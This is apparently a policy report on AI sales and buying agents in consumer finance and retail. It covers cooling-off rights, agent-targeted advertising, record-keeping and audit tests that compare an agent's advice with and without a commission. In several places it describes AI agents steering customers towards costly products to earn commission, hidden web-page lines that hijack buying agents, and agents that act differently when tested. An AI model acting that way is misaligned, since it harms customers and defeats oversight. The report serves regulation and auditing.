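Sellers can use the right to cancel as a reason to buy. The New Daily's *Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us* (2016) reports that Australian telemarketers and door-to-door sellers used cooling-off periods to push people into unnecessary purchases. Telling buyers they can always cancel is an effective sales tactic if hardly anyone cancels. In Sovern's survey, 31% of sellers who answered the question thought the right made buyers more willing to buy. An AI agent could learn this tactic from sales data without being instructed to use it, so the app should explain the right to cancel in fixed text, and the agent should not use that right as a selling point.

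### Why delay does little against steering

A cooling-off period has an advantage over rules against manipulation because the customer can cancel without proving that the agent misled them, and a court doesn't have to examine how the bank trained the agent.

But an AI agent on the customer's phone can keep selling after a door-to-door seller would have gone home. It can congratulate the customer on a wise choice, send a chart that makes the purchase look good on day three and offer a bonus on day thirteen. Human sellers make follow-up calls too, but each one takes up their time. If the agent keeps selling throughout the fourteen days, the customer may never get the calm period that the law is meant to provide.

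Investments raise a different problem, because a full refund would let customers keep the gains and hand the losses to the bank. A standard approximation for pricing an option gives the cost of such a promise. If the fund's price varies by 15% a year, which is fairly typical for shares, the right to a full refund at any point up to day fourteen is worth roughly

0.4 × $100,000 × 15% × √(14 ÷ 365) ≈ $1,200.

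That would use up the bank's first-year fee, so lawmakers had good reason to exclude funds. They could instead let customers leave at the current market price without a charge. Most ordinary funds already allow this, so the customer who regrets Friday's purchase on Monday can usually sell. A cancellation right is worth more for products that are expensive to leave, such as annuities with surrender charges.

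Most steered customers, however, will not regret their choice on Monday. In the first fourteen days, the higher fee costs the customer about $38, while ordinary market movements could easily change the fund's value by $2,900 in either direction, so the customer could not tell from the balance whether they had chosen badly. In the bookshop experiment, some people changed their minds only when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The bank's customer needs that kind of information more than extra time.

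### Silence, notice or confirmation

A regulator could strengthen a right to cancel by barring the agent from contacting the customer during the cancellation period, or by requiring that the customer be told what they bought or be asked to confirm the purchase.

| Design | What happens | What it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | The agent may answer questions but may not promote the product during the period | Continued pressure | The customer learns nothing new |
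| Notice | A few days later, the app names the sponsored product, its cost and a cheaper alternative | Ignorance of the conflict and of the right to leave | People may ignore it |
| Confirmation | The sale goes through only if the customer agrees again when asked | Inertia and pressure | Some good purchases never go through |

Silence is the simplest measure to require, and it is easy to check because the bank has a record of every message its agent sends. The rule should ban praise for the purchase and offers designed to keep the customer, as well as new sales pitches. It should still allow the agent to answer a direct question or pass on something the customer needs to know, such as a failed payment. No experiment appears to have tested this measure with AI agents, and on its own it would probably change few decisions.

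For an ordinary fund, a notice looks like the best choice. It might read: "On Friday you chose the bank's own fund, which costs about $1,200 a year. An index fund with similar risk costs about $200. You can switch now or keep your choice." It should end with a button for each option. The EU's reminder, sent between day one and day seven, has the right timing, but it is only required to mention the right to withdraw, not who profits or what else was available.

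If the bank sent a short notice to a hundred house-fund customers and it persuaded only five to switch, roughly the effect of the bookshop's reveal, those five would together save about $223,000 over twenty years.

Judging by the Australian experiment, asking customers to confirm would probably change more decisions, but it can harm those who never reply. If their $100,000 stays in an account that pays nothing, while the house fund would have grown by 5% a year before its 1.2% fee, they lose about $3,800 in the first year. That is nearly four times the extra cost of choosing the house fund over the index fund. A regulator that focused only on preventing steering could leave these customers worse off than the bank's agent would.

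Asking customers to confirm a purchase makes more sense when a mistake is expensive to reverse and waiting does little harm, as with a pension transfer or an annuity. The firm should contact the customer after two or three days, show the charges and alternatives again, and follow up if it hears nothing. If the customer asks to speak to a person at that stage, it should be someone who had no part in the sale.

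## When the buyer also uses an AI agent

Most of the protections described so far work by getting a person to notice something, such as a sponsorship label or the difference between a 0.2% fee and a 1.2% fee. If the customer had sent a buying agent to deal with the bank's agent that Friday night, no person would have had to read these disclosures.

Consumers still rarely leave an entire purchase to an AI agent. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) cites a survey in which 46% of EU consumers used AI tools to discover products. Fewer let the tools make the payment. The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) describes early shopping agents that search, compare and start simple actions but still ask the user to confirm.

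### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a shopper in France tells a buying agent to spend up to €300 on a tent for camping in snow. At each step of the purchase, at least one protection depends on a human reader.

1. In the mandate, the shopper sets the purpose, the budget and how much the agent may do alone. This may be the only time a human decides anything, but EU law concentrates its protection later, around the moment of sale.
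2. The agent searches shops and comparison services. Sites that rank other sellers' offers must disclose their main criteria and any paid placement, and here only software receives the disclosure.
3. The agent meets the offers. Rules against false countdown clocks and disguised advertising protect people who look at the page.
4. The agent chooses a tent. The shop must first supply a long list of facts, which lawmakers wrote so that a person could make an informed decision.
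5. The agent pays. The order button must carry words such as "order with obligation to pay", so that the consumer explicitly accepts the cost.
6. The shop sends notice of the contract and of the 14-day right to withdraw. If the agent manages the inbox, the shopper may see only "Tent ordered, €289".

Software should handle the fourth step better than people do. Long disclosures overwhelm human shoppers, but an agent can read every line, compare it with product tests and find the statement that the tent is for summer use. Busch therefore suggests that sellers might have to provide more information, and in machine-readable form.

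Payment is harder to fix. Some agents operate a browser and can click the order button. Others exchange messages with the shop through a shared standard, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol, without using an order button, so the shop can't comply with a rule about how that button works. It is also unclear whether an agent can accept the cost on the consumer's behalf. Busch proposes "compliance by protocol", which means building legal requirements into the standards. A protocol could reject any order that lacked the total price and a record of what the user had authorised.

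### Who is bound when software makes the deal

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 American states have adopted, two computer programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing. The act covers programs that act wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, concludes that today's buying agents can probably bind their users.

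The Act contains a defence for errors, which contract terms can't remove. FPF reads it as letting people out of an agent's purchase if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The Act's wording is narrower and covers only errors that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. For example, a shopper who mistakenly orders 11 tents instead of 1 through a shop's chatbot, with no chance to review the order, can get out of the purchase by promptly telling the shop and returning the tents unused.

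If the shopper's own buying agent orders 11 tents, the defence doesn't suit the case well. The shopper would probably have to rely on the general law of mistake or claim against the agent's operator, whose terms may disclaim liability. FPF notes that courts might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts the whole risk on users. Operators are adding confirmation prompts, spending limits and logs of the agent's decisions. A log would help the shopper prove that they had asked for one tent.

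EU and British consumer law has no equivalent provision for buying agents, and Busch considers the lack of clear rules on such contracts one of the most urgent gaps. Whether a seller acted unfairly usually depends on how its conduct affects an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A seller breaks the law by misleading or pressuring that person into a decision they would not otherwise have made. In *Custobots and consumer law*, Malloch and Rust (2026) ask whether this test will still be appropriate when agents deal with other agents.

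A shop could hide a line in its web page, invisible to people, that instructs AI agents to choose its summer tent for buyers who need one for snow. The line can't mislead consumers directly because they can't see it, but a consumer's agent may follow it and buy the tent. A court could still hold the shop liable by treating the agent's purchase as the consumer's own distorted decision. In its paper, the CMA takes the position that consumer law applies whether people or AI make the decisions, which supports that reading.

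The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, may settle the point. It would replace the main EU directive on unfair commercial practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) quotes its ban on interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers", but a court would still have to decide whether tricking a consumer's software counts. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, lists shopping agents among the subjects the proposal would regulate. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), think the Act's protection of consumers in relation to AI agents needs closer study. Neither the Parliament nor the member states have taken a position yet, and the Act would apply a year after entering into force.

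### Whether a loyal agent could replace sales rules

If every buyer had a loyal agent, much of sales regulation would be mostly unnecessary. The agent could compare the bank's two funds in under a second. It would not feel rude turning the bank down or need three days for the pressure of a sales visit to fade. According to the CMA's paper, people with the least time or confidence to shop around could gain the most. If enough customers used such agents, the bank would have to cut its 1.2% fee or lose their business.

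Busch expects agents to resist countdown clocks and emotional advertising, but calls this benefit plausible rather than proven, because research has not settled whether language models share human biases. Agents also have weaknesses that people lack. Malicious instructions hidden in a page can hijack an agent, and changes to a photograph too slight for a person to see can change how the agent interprets it.

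Ordinary marketing can work on agents too. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which sponsored tags, list positions and promotional wording changed which products agents chose. In a 2025 experiment, Amine Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents tended to penalize products tagged as sponsored, which gives sellers a strong reason to leave the tag off.

The more serious objection is that sellers may pay the agent's operator. The CMA's paper calls this the risk that the agent is not a "faithful servant". The legal scholars Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (The Regulatory Review) that a biased algorithm presented as neutral may be much harder to detect than a biased salesperson.

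The bank's funds show how strong the temptation could be. The house fund brings in $1,200 in its first year, so the bank could pay a buying agent's operator $600 for the customer and keep the other half. The index fund brings in only $200, so its provider can't match that offer out of the first year's fee, however good the fund is. Where operators accept commission, the provider of a more expensive product can often outbid the provider of a better one.

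Loyal buying agents would weaken the case for rules against sales pressure but strengthen the case for rules about who pays the agent, including the fiduciary duties some scholars propose. People who shop for themselves would still need protection from sales pressure.

### Advertising that only software sees

Sellers can also reach a buying agent through the tools it uses. For the survey of Model Context Protocol servers described earlier, Pouryousef and colleagues collected 332,130 server addresses from public sources such as directories and software registries. Servers at 101,363 of those addresses accepted a connection without a login and listed their tools on 12 November 2026. The researchers then called more than 355,000 tools that only read information, and about 214,000 returned usable results.

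They found evidence of advertising on 579 servers. Of these, 495 mentioned paid content in their descriptions, 226 returned advertisements, and 142 did both. Advertising was even rarer in software packages that run on the user's computer, appearing in 52 of 122,656.

The trade looks small so far, although companies are preparing for it to grow. Researchers identified 173 advertising networks aimed at agents, but only 10 server descriptions mentioned one. The count excludes 159,724 addresses that required a login.

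The advertisements that did reach agents disclosed very little.

| What the advertisement disclosed | Share of 6,499 advertisements |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| An explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| A separation from ordinary results | 6.5% |
| Why the server selected it | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

Asking to buy something, rather than asking about it, changed which advertisements each tool returned but not how well it disclosed them. A standard browser ad-blocking list matched only 4.5% of the links.

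American and European disclosure rules depend on the user seeing an advertisement next to its label. A buyer's AI agent reads the label as just more text and may leave it out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching standard fields to every paid item that name the advertiser, the reason for selection and the link's destination. The user's app could then display these fields regardless of what the model wrote. This is a good idea for the same reason that the bank should show its own disclosures as fixed text. But it relies on the same server operators who mostly leave advertisements unlabelled now. An app could catch some omissions by checking links for the codes that earn a commission.

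### Proposals for buying agents

The most detailed proposal comes from the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model laws. Its members adopted a set of rules on "digital assistants" in April 2025, as ELI (2025) announced. They have no legal force. A later ELI summary covers the main duties:

- Under Article 6, the operator must let the user confirm purchases, object to them or opt out entirely.
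- Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest and require a warning if the operator learns that a seller is a problem.
- Article 22 limits the user's responsibility when the agent departs from what the user could reasonably expect.

The rules would also bar traders from designing web pages that materially impair an agent's ability to do its job. That would cover the hidden line about the summer tent without any need to argue about the average consumer.

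Under Article 22, the shopper whose agent ordered 11 tents might not be bound by the order, whereas American law would probably enforce it. The shop may have done nothing wrong, and Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questions whether releasing the shopper is fair to traders. The loss should fall on the operator, because it can test and repair the agent. The model rules do address operators' liability to third parties, but Tang thinks some of these provisions may be too burdensome. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, similarly warned that parts of the rules could hold back innovation.

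*Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* (Twigg-Flesner, 2025) recommends the rules as a template for British law, but Twigg-Flesner was one of their main drafters, so he is not a neutral judge. ELI is now working on standard contract terms for automated purchases, and the project is due to end in March 2027.

Busch, another of the drafters, would make the law stricter the less the human does. An agent that buys by itself might have to ask for confirmation above a certain price or for certain kinds of product. Busch also suggests a duty of "loyalty by design" and is particularly concerned about agents built into a device's operating system, because they could become the only way to reach a customer. That warning does not favour Apple or Microsoft, which were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared.

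Bartholomew and Becher want audited labels showing how an agent weighs its recommendations, a right for users to move their preferences to a competing agent, and an off button. The CMA's paper also supports portable data, because shoppers who can't take their history with them can't easily leave an agent that starts favouring sponsors.

The CMA's paper considers an agent that manages a household's shopping, bills and subscriptions. The operator should disclose incentives, obtain confirmation before high-risk actions, keep audit logs and make clear who is liable if the agent exceeds its instructions. This fits the CMA's guidance, which already holds businesses responsible for what their agents do. The CMA proposes no new legislation and rejects sweeping regulation.

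Confirmation relies on a person reading what they are shown, so it has the same limits as disclosure. A shopper who has approved forty purchases may approve the next without looking, so it makes sense to ask for confirmation only on decisions like the $100,000 investment.

### Cancelling automatically

Cancellation rights cost sellers little because people rarely use them. A buying agent could use them whenever doing so would benefit the buyer. It could keep checking prices for the fourteen days after buying the tent and, if it found the same one for less elsewhere, return the first and buy that instead. An agent that operates a browser can already press the EU's withdrawal button. Busch suggests adding a "withdrawal API" that would let software cancel directly.

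The cost could be considerable. Suppose the shop makes €60 on each tent that a customer keeps and loses €25 on each one that comes back, after refunding the original delivery and discounting the returned tent. Its average profit per order is

2% returned: 0.98 × €60 − 0.02 × €25 = €58.30

20% returned: 0.80 × €60 − 0.20 × €25 = €43.00.

The shop would have to charge about €19 more per tent to recover the difference, assuming it sold just as many. Shoppers without agents would pay that increase too. Under EU rules the buyer usually pays return postage, which limits the problem. A buyer gains nothing by having an agent return a tent to save €8 if the postage costs €10.

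The economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney used payment-card records for ten popular subscriptions to estimate that customers' inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%. An agent that cancelled every unused subscription would eliminate much of that extra revenue. Sellers might respond by raising prices or offering fewer free trials, but customers who forget to cancel have no duty to subsidise other customers.

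Of the rights a buyer's agent could exercise automatically, a full refund on investments would be the most expensive. The earlier estimate of about $1,200 for a fourteen-day refund on the bank's fund assumed that customers would claim the refund whenever they would gain from it. Most people wouldn't, but a buying agent could come close to doing so, which strengthens the case for keeping funds outside the right to withdraw.

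Sellers will be tempted to block agents that cancel too often. ELI's model rules would generally forbid sellers from blocking agents, but could allow exceptions, for example for bulk buying of concert tickets. A better response to costly returns is to let sellers charge what a return costs them, as long as they disclose the charge before the sale.

Automatic cancellation can also serve the operator instead of the user. If an operator earns a commission each time its agent moves someone to a new broadband contract, it profits from moving them often, much as a broker profits from excessive trading. The agent should therefore show the user what each switch saved and what the operator earned from it.

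## Recording and testing what an AI agent tells customers

A bank can promise that its AI agent ignores how much each fund earns the bank. Checking that promise requires a record of what the agent told customers, and knowing what it would have told them if the funds had earned the bank different amounts. American brokerage firms already keep such records for their human staff, and most of that system works for software too. Finding out what the agent would have said takes an experiment, which is much easier to run on an AI agent than on a salesperson.

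### How firms supervise human sellers

Under FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, a brokerage firm must put its supervision procedures in writing and assign every registered salesperson to a named supervisor. Supervisors may not oversee their own work or, in most firms, have their pay set by the people they oversee. The firm must also guard against supervisors being lenient with someone who brings in a lot of revenue. Qualified managers review trades and messages to customers, and opening an email doesn't count as reviewing it. They can concentrate on the riskiest trades and messages, but they must record who reviewed each message, when, and what they did about any serious problem.

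Firms also have managers approve scripts and brochures before staff use them. Supervisors listen to a sample of calls. EU investment firms must record calls that may lead to a trade and keep the recordings for at least five years. Software produces exception reports, which list activity that crosses a preset limit, such as a salesperson selling far more of one fund than colleagues do.

| Control on human sellers | Equivalent for an AI agent | Where the match is poor |
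|---|---|---|
| Approved script | Approved instructions, with fixed text for disclosures | The agent still writes its own answers |
| Retained messages | Every conversation, linked to the exact version of the agent | Several people and companies shaped each answer |
| Sampled calls | Software reads every conversation and people check a random sample | The software may miss the same things as the agent |
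| Named supervisor | A named person who can change the agent or switch it off | That person may have a sales target |
| Exception report | An alert when recommendations of one fund rise | The agent has no colleagues to compare it with |

An exception report exposes a rogue salesperson by comparing their sales with those of honest colleagues. If one AI agent serves every customer and favours the firm's own fund, its biased sales set the average, so the report doesn't flag them.

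The rule on supervisors' conflicts of interest applies well to AI agents. A product manager whose bonus depends on what the agent sells should not sign off on its conversations. Firms must also capture and answer every written complaint. A customer who types "you told me this was the cheap one" has made a written complaint, so the agent has to pass it to a person rather than just reassure the customer.

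### What FINRA and the SEC have said about AI

In May 2024, FINRA confirmed that its communications rules cover a firm's chatbot messages to investors, and that Regulation Best Interest applies when AI makes a recommendation to a retail customer. How closely the firm must supervise a message depends partly on how many people receive it. A manager must approve most promotional material in advance if it goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days, while firms have more freedom over messages to fewer people. An AI agent fits neither category well, because it writes a new message for each customer but may give ten thousand of them nearly the same advice in a month.

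FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes to let firms decide, according to risk, which messages need approval in advance. Relevant factors include whether a message recommends an investment, promotes an affiliate's product or appears tailored to one person. The bank's agent does all of these when it recommends the house fund, so the bank should treat it as high-risk. Nobody can approve a sentence before the agent writes it, so the practical substitute is to test the agent before launch. Retail material that recommends a security must currently disclose whether the person who prepared it has a financial interest in that security. The proposal would delete this specific duty, and firms would rely instead on the general requirement to be fair and balanced. FINRA took comments until 11 September 2026, and any change needs the SEC's approval.

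FINRA's fullest statement on AI is in its annual oversight report for 2026 (FINRA, 2025), which gives generative AI its own section for the first time. The report creates no new duties, but it suggests that firms test AI tools for accuracy and reliability, store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people check regularly for errors and bias. This is much more specific than the previous year's advice, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

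FINRA warns that AI agents may exceed their authority, that their many steps can be hard to trace, and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors. A bank that rewards its agent for selling the 1.2% fund has that problem. But FINRA doesn't mention commission here, and it uses "bias" to mean outputs skewed by a model's design or by limited or outdated data. A firm could follow all of this advice without checking whether its agent favours the products that pay best.

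In January 2026, Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, wrote in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that AI agents may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision depends on. By then, firms were exploring agents that talk to people and agents that execute trades.

FINRA published its oversight report for 2027 on 7 December. A quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, double the share a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). The suggested safeguards for agents include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. Keeping the bank's agent out of the trading system would stop it from buying the house fund without permission, but wouldn't help a customer who follows the agent's advice and places the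 order themselves.

The SEC has mostly told firms what its examiners will look for. In fiscal 2026, they were to assess advisers' policies for monitoring AI (Dorsey, *SEC 2026 Examination Priorities*, 2025). The priorities for fiscal 2027, which the SEC announced on 23 October, refer to "super intelligence" and other advanced technologies (SEC, 2026). Examiners will also check whether financial incentives bias investment advice and whether brokers weigh costs and alternatives (Almazora, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, 2026). An agent that steers customers towards the firm's own funds raises both technology and conflict concerns, and an examiner who looked at only one could easily miss the steering.

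### What the bank should keep

SEC rules require brokers to keep communications about their business for at least three years. These clearly include a customer's conversation with the bank's agent, but neither the SEC nor FINRA has settled whether they include what staff type into AI tools. Diamond and Sheridan give the arguments on both sides in *AI Prompts and Responses*. The arguments against are that a prompt resembles a spreadsheet command, which nobody would call a communication, and that the rule covers only communications relating to the firm's "business as such". The argument for is that a prompt can work like an internal memo, and investigators could use it to see how the firm reached a decision.

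The same doubt could arise over whether the bank must keep an agent's hidden instructions, but the better view is that it must. An email from a sales manager telling staff to "prefer house funds where possible" would be a record, since the SEC's rule expressly covers inter-office memoranda. The bank shouldn't escape the duty to keep that order by giving it to software instead.

Suppose a customer who took the agent's advice in March complains in September, after the bank has changed both the model and the instructions. To find out why the agent recommended the house fund, the bank would need:

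- **Model version:** the exact version that answered, since a supplier can change a model without changing its name.
- **Instructions:** the full hidden text in force that day, including anything the system added about this customer.
- **Catalogue:** every fund the agent could have offered, with its fee, including the ones it never mentioned.
- **Commission data:** what the bank earned from each fund, and whether the agent or its ranking software had access to those figures.
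- **Transcript:** both sides of the conversation, plus the labels, warnings and buttons on the screen.
- **Actions:** each search, tool call and order, with the time and the result.

If the bank trained the model, it should also keep a description of what the training rewarded. Storage limits don't justify keeping less. A 3,000-word conversation takes up about 20 kilobytes as plain text, so a million would fit on an ordinary phone.

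The bank can use these records to rerun the conversation, changing one item at a time, such as the commission. It can do this only while the old model exists. Suppliers retire models, so the bank's contract should guarantee access to the old model for as long as customers can complain.

### Why a proper transcript can hide a biased pattern

Suppose 1,000 customers ask the agent about the two funds. It recommends the house fund to 250 of them, but would have recommended it to only 200 if the bank earned the same from both. Each of the 250 conversations contains a plausible reason for the recommendation, such as wanting a professional to watch the money or disliking tobacco shares. A supervisor could read all 250 without finding a false statement or a missing warning, and would have no way to pick out the 50 extra recommendations. If those 50 customers had $100,000 each and no real need for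 anything the house fund offers, together they would lose about $2.2 million over twenty years.

Reading messages works well for faults that show in a single message. FINRA staff reviewed more than 1,300 communications by paid social-media promoters for 15 firms and found that about 70% broke the rules, according to Financial Planning's *FINRA officials weigh firms' use of AI, finfluencers*. About 55% failed to disclose that they were paid advertisements, which a reviewer can spot in one post. But steering may show only in how often an agent recommends something. In Li's headphone experiment, every steered recommendation that a model reviewed looked sound on its own.

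### Testing the agent with and without the commission

The bank can measure the effect of the money by running two copies of its agent that differ in nothing else.

1. Before starting, the auditor writes down what counts as a recommendation, how many conversations to run and which groups of customers to examine separately.
2. The auditor creates simulated customers, played by a language model, with a realistic range of ages, savings, debts, goals and ways of typing. Each customer has a twin with the same facts and the same opening message.
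3. The bank sets up the two copies. The commission copy has the real earnings data and any instructions about house products. In the other copy, every fund earns the bank the same amount, and the instructions don't mention who owns which fund.
4. A computer randomly sends one twin to each copy. Both copies run at the same time, so that a fault or an update affects them equally.
5. The auditor records which fund the agent recommended, preferably from the order screen it prepares. If a model has to judge the answer from the text, it shouldn't know which copy produced it, and people should check some of its judgements.
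6. The auditor compares the two recommendation rates.

Suppose the agent recommends the house fund in 273 of 1,090 conversations (25%) with the commission and 218 of 1,090 (20%) without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Since only the commission differed, the auditor can conclude that it changed the agent's advice.

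This comparison would miss a bias that the agent learned in training. If past rewards trained it to favour the house fund, both copies will recommend that fund, and the difference between them will be close to zero. The auditor can test for this by swapping the funds' names, so that the house fund's name appears on the product that charges 0.2%. An agent that chooses by fee will recommend the lower-fee product both before and after the swap, while one that learned to favour the bank's fund may change its recommendation to follow the name. The comparison would also miss a restricted catalogue, because two copies that can offer only the house fund will recommend it equally often. The auditor therefore has to check separately which products the bank left out of the catalogue.

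A bank that reports no bias in its AI agent should also show that its test can detect bias. The simplest way is to test another copy of the agent that has been explicitly told to push the bank's own fund. If the test doesn't detect that bias, its other results are unreliable.

### How many conversations the test needs

The number of conversations in each arm (the group of customers who meet one copy) is approximately

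*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₁ is the recommendation rate without the commission and *p*₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a starting rate of 20%,

a rise to 25%: 7.84 × (0.1600 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090 per arm

a rise to 22%: 7.84 × (0.1600 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,500 per arm.

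Using twins can reduce these numbers. The formula treats the two arms as unrelated, in which case about 35% of pairs in the first test would get different answers. If the customer's facts largely determined the answer, so that only 20% of pairs got different answers, about 620 pairs would be enough.

The table compares the cost of simulated conversations with that of human mystery shopping, assuming 50 cents per conversation and $200 per visit by a trained shopper. Both prices are illustrative and leave out the staff time needed to design the test, which would probably be the largest cost of the AI version.

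| Rise to detect | Conversations in both arms | Simulated customers | Human shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 25% | 2,180 | $1,090 | $436,000 |
| 20% to 22% | 13,000 | $6,500 | $2.6 million |

Mystery shopping can show that people give bad advice, but it can rarely isolate commission as the cause. When mystery shoppers visited advisers in Boston, for example, no one could have made the advisers forget which products paid best.

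The larger test is worth running if many customers use the agent. If 100,000 customers a year ask about the funds, a rise of two percentage points moves 2,000 of them into the house fund. If each invests $100,000, together they would pay an extra $2 million in fees in the first year. The smaller test would often miss a rise of that size. Even if it found a rate of 20% in both groups, the true difference could be as large as 3.4 points, so the bank should publish that range instead of announcing that its agent is unbiased.

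### How the test can mislead

Simulated customers tend to state their age, savings and goals in tidy sentences, while a real customer may write "got some money from mum, what do i do with it". If the agent steers people mainly when they are vague, the test will understate the problem. One sign of this is that test conversations contain far more of the facts an adviser needs than real ones do. Another is that the commission copy recommends the house fund to 20% of simulated customers, while the live agent recommends it to 27% of real customers in similar circumstances. If either sign appears, the auditor should rebuild the simulated customers around opening messages that real customers have agreed to share, and also have a few dozen human testers use the app.

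If the gap remains with realistic customers, the agent may be behaving differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this, using software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they ran. A deployer could do the same by sending new accounts with no history to a better-behaved copy of the agent. A language model can also behave differently under test without anyone intending it, since models sometimes identify a situation as artificial in their written reasoning. To check, the auditor can run the same conversations through the test system and through ordinary-looking accounts in the live app. If the agent recommends house funds more often in the live app, that suggests something in the system treats tests differently.

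An update can make a test result out of date, so the bank should repeat the full test whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the catalogue or what it earns from a fund. It also needs a way to detect changes its supplier didn't announce, such as putting the same 200 conversations to the agent every night. If the agent normally recommends a house fund in 20% of conversations, about 40 of the 200 should end that way, and more than 57 would be very unlikely by chance. Combining a week's 1,400 conversations would reveal a rise of a little over three percentage points.

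When an agent personalises its answers, it may steer only some customers, and an overall average can hide this. Suppose the commission affects only customers over 65, who make up a tenth of the total, and raises their rate from 20% to 45%. The overall rate then rises to just 22.5%, and a test with 1,090 conversations per arm would miss the change about 70% of the time. But each arm includes about 109 customers over 65, and an auditor who analysed them separately would need only around 50 to detect a difference that large. This kind of steering appears as a much wider gap in one group than in the others. An auditor who checks twenty groups at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm, so the written plan should list the groups to examine. Some simulated customers should also return over several weeks, because an agent that remembers earlier conversations may treat a returning customer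 differently from a new one.

Privacy law limits how much of the evidence the bank can keep and use. People tell chatbots about illnesses and divorces while asking about money, and European and British data-protection law requires companies to delete personal data once they have no good reason to keep it. A legal duty to keep records is a good reason, but it doesn't let the marketing department search the conversations for sales ideas. The bank can remove names and account numbers, restrict who may read the rest, and delete each conversation when the retention period ends.

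If the bank removes too much from a conversation, it can no longer explain the advice. A record that says "customer mentioned [removed]" doesn't help explain a recommendation if the missing words were "I need the money for surgery in May". Before deleting the originals, the bank can rerun a small sample of conversations in both edited and unedited form. If the edited versions lead to changed recommendations more often than the unedited ones do, the bank is probably removing too much. Simulated customers have no privacy to protect, so the bank can keep their conversations indefinitely and show them to any outside auditor.

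## Where enforcement against AI agents breaks down

An audit can show that the bank's agent favours the house fund, but it doesn't return money to customers. To compensate them, somebody has to detect the harm, prove a breach, find a responsible company that can pay, and get the payment to them. Enforcement against human advisers often fails at these steps too, so an AI agent should be judged against that record.

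### How well the human system works

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) tracked about 1.2 million American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. Roughly one in thirteen had a record of misconduct. The study counted only cases that went against the adviser, such as a settled customer dispute, a regulator's penalty or a departure from a firm after allegations. In disputes with customers and regulators, one in four allegations was that an investment was unsuitable.

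Advisers with a misconduct record were five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. Among offenders, 27% had a second record, compared with the roughly 2% expected if misconduct were a matter of bad luck. Employers were fairly strict, and almost half of offenders had left their firm by the following year. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, often at a firm that already employed more offenders. Anyone can look up an adviser's record, though the economists suspect that many customers don't know the records exist. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary investors and in counties with older and less educated residents.

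The median settlement was $40,000, and settlements cost the industry nearly half a billion dollars a year. That is less than $2 a year for every $100,000 that advisers helped to manage, while the bank's house fund brings in $1,200 on the same sum. Honest advisers presumably handled most of that money, but settlements alone would have given a firm little reason to stop bad advice.

### Harm that nobody reports

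About half of these misconduct records began with a customer's dispute and only one in six with a regulator's action. The system therefore depends on customers noticing a problem, which they rarely do when an adviser has steered them towards a worse product. Egan and colleagues also cite research suggesting that advisers steer clients this way without committing misconduct, so their figures probably leave out most steering.

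Pennsylvania has shown that an enforcer can start a case without waiting for someone to complain. In 2026 a state investigator opened a free account on Character.AI, a service where users talk to AI characters, and searched for "psychiatry". According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a character called Emilie offered to assess the investigator for depression, claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false licence number. The state sued on 1 May under its medical practice law, which lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof of harm.

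Financial regulators could send investigators to the bank's agent in the same way, but they would need many conversations to detect steering.

### Proving a breach

An American investor who sues for securities fraud generally has to show that the seller misled them knowingly or recklessly. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, but an agent that recommends a fund with a 1.2% fee and states the fee correctly may not have misled anyone.

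Laws against unfair or abusive practices cover more than deception. New York's FAIR Business Practices Act adds both terms to a consumer law that previously covered only deceptive practices, Mondaq reports. "Abusive" is a term from federal consumer-finance law, where it includes taking unreasonable advantage of people who reasonably rely on a company to act in their interests. That definition fits steering by an adviser fairly well. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied the term to comparison sites that favour whichever products pay them more. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the withdrawal did not change the statute.

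Even good statistical evidence may not help an individual customer. In the earlier example, the agent recommended the house fund to 250 customers but would have recommended it to only 200 without the commission. For any one of the 250, the chance that the commission changed the recommendation is

50 ÷ 250 = 20%.

A civil court normally asks whether the breach more likely than not caused the loss. On this evidence alone, all 250 customers could lose their cases, although the bank's bias cost the group about $2.2 million. A regulator can avoid this problem by dividing that sum among all 250, about $8,900 each. Some customers would be compensated for losses they hadn't suffered, but the bank wouldn't keep the proceeds.

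### Several companies to blame

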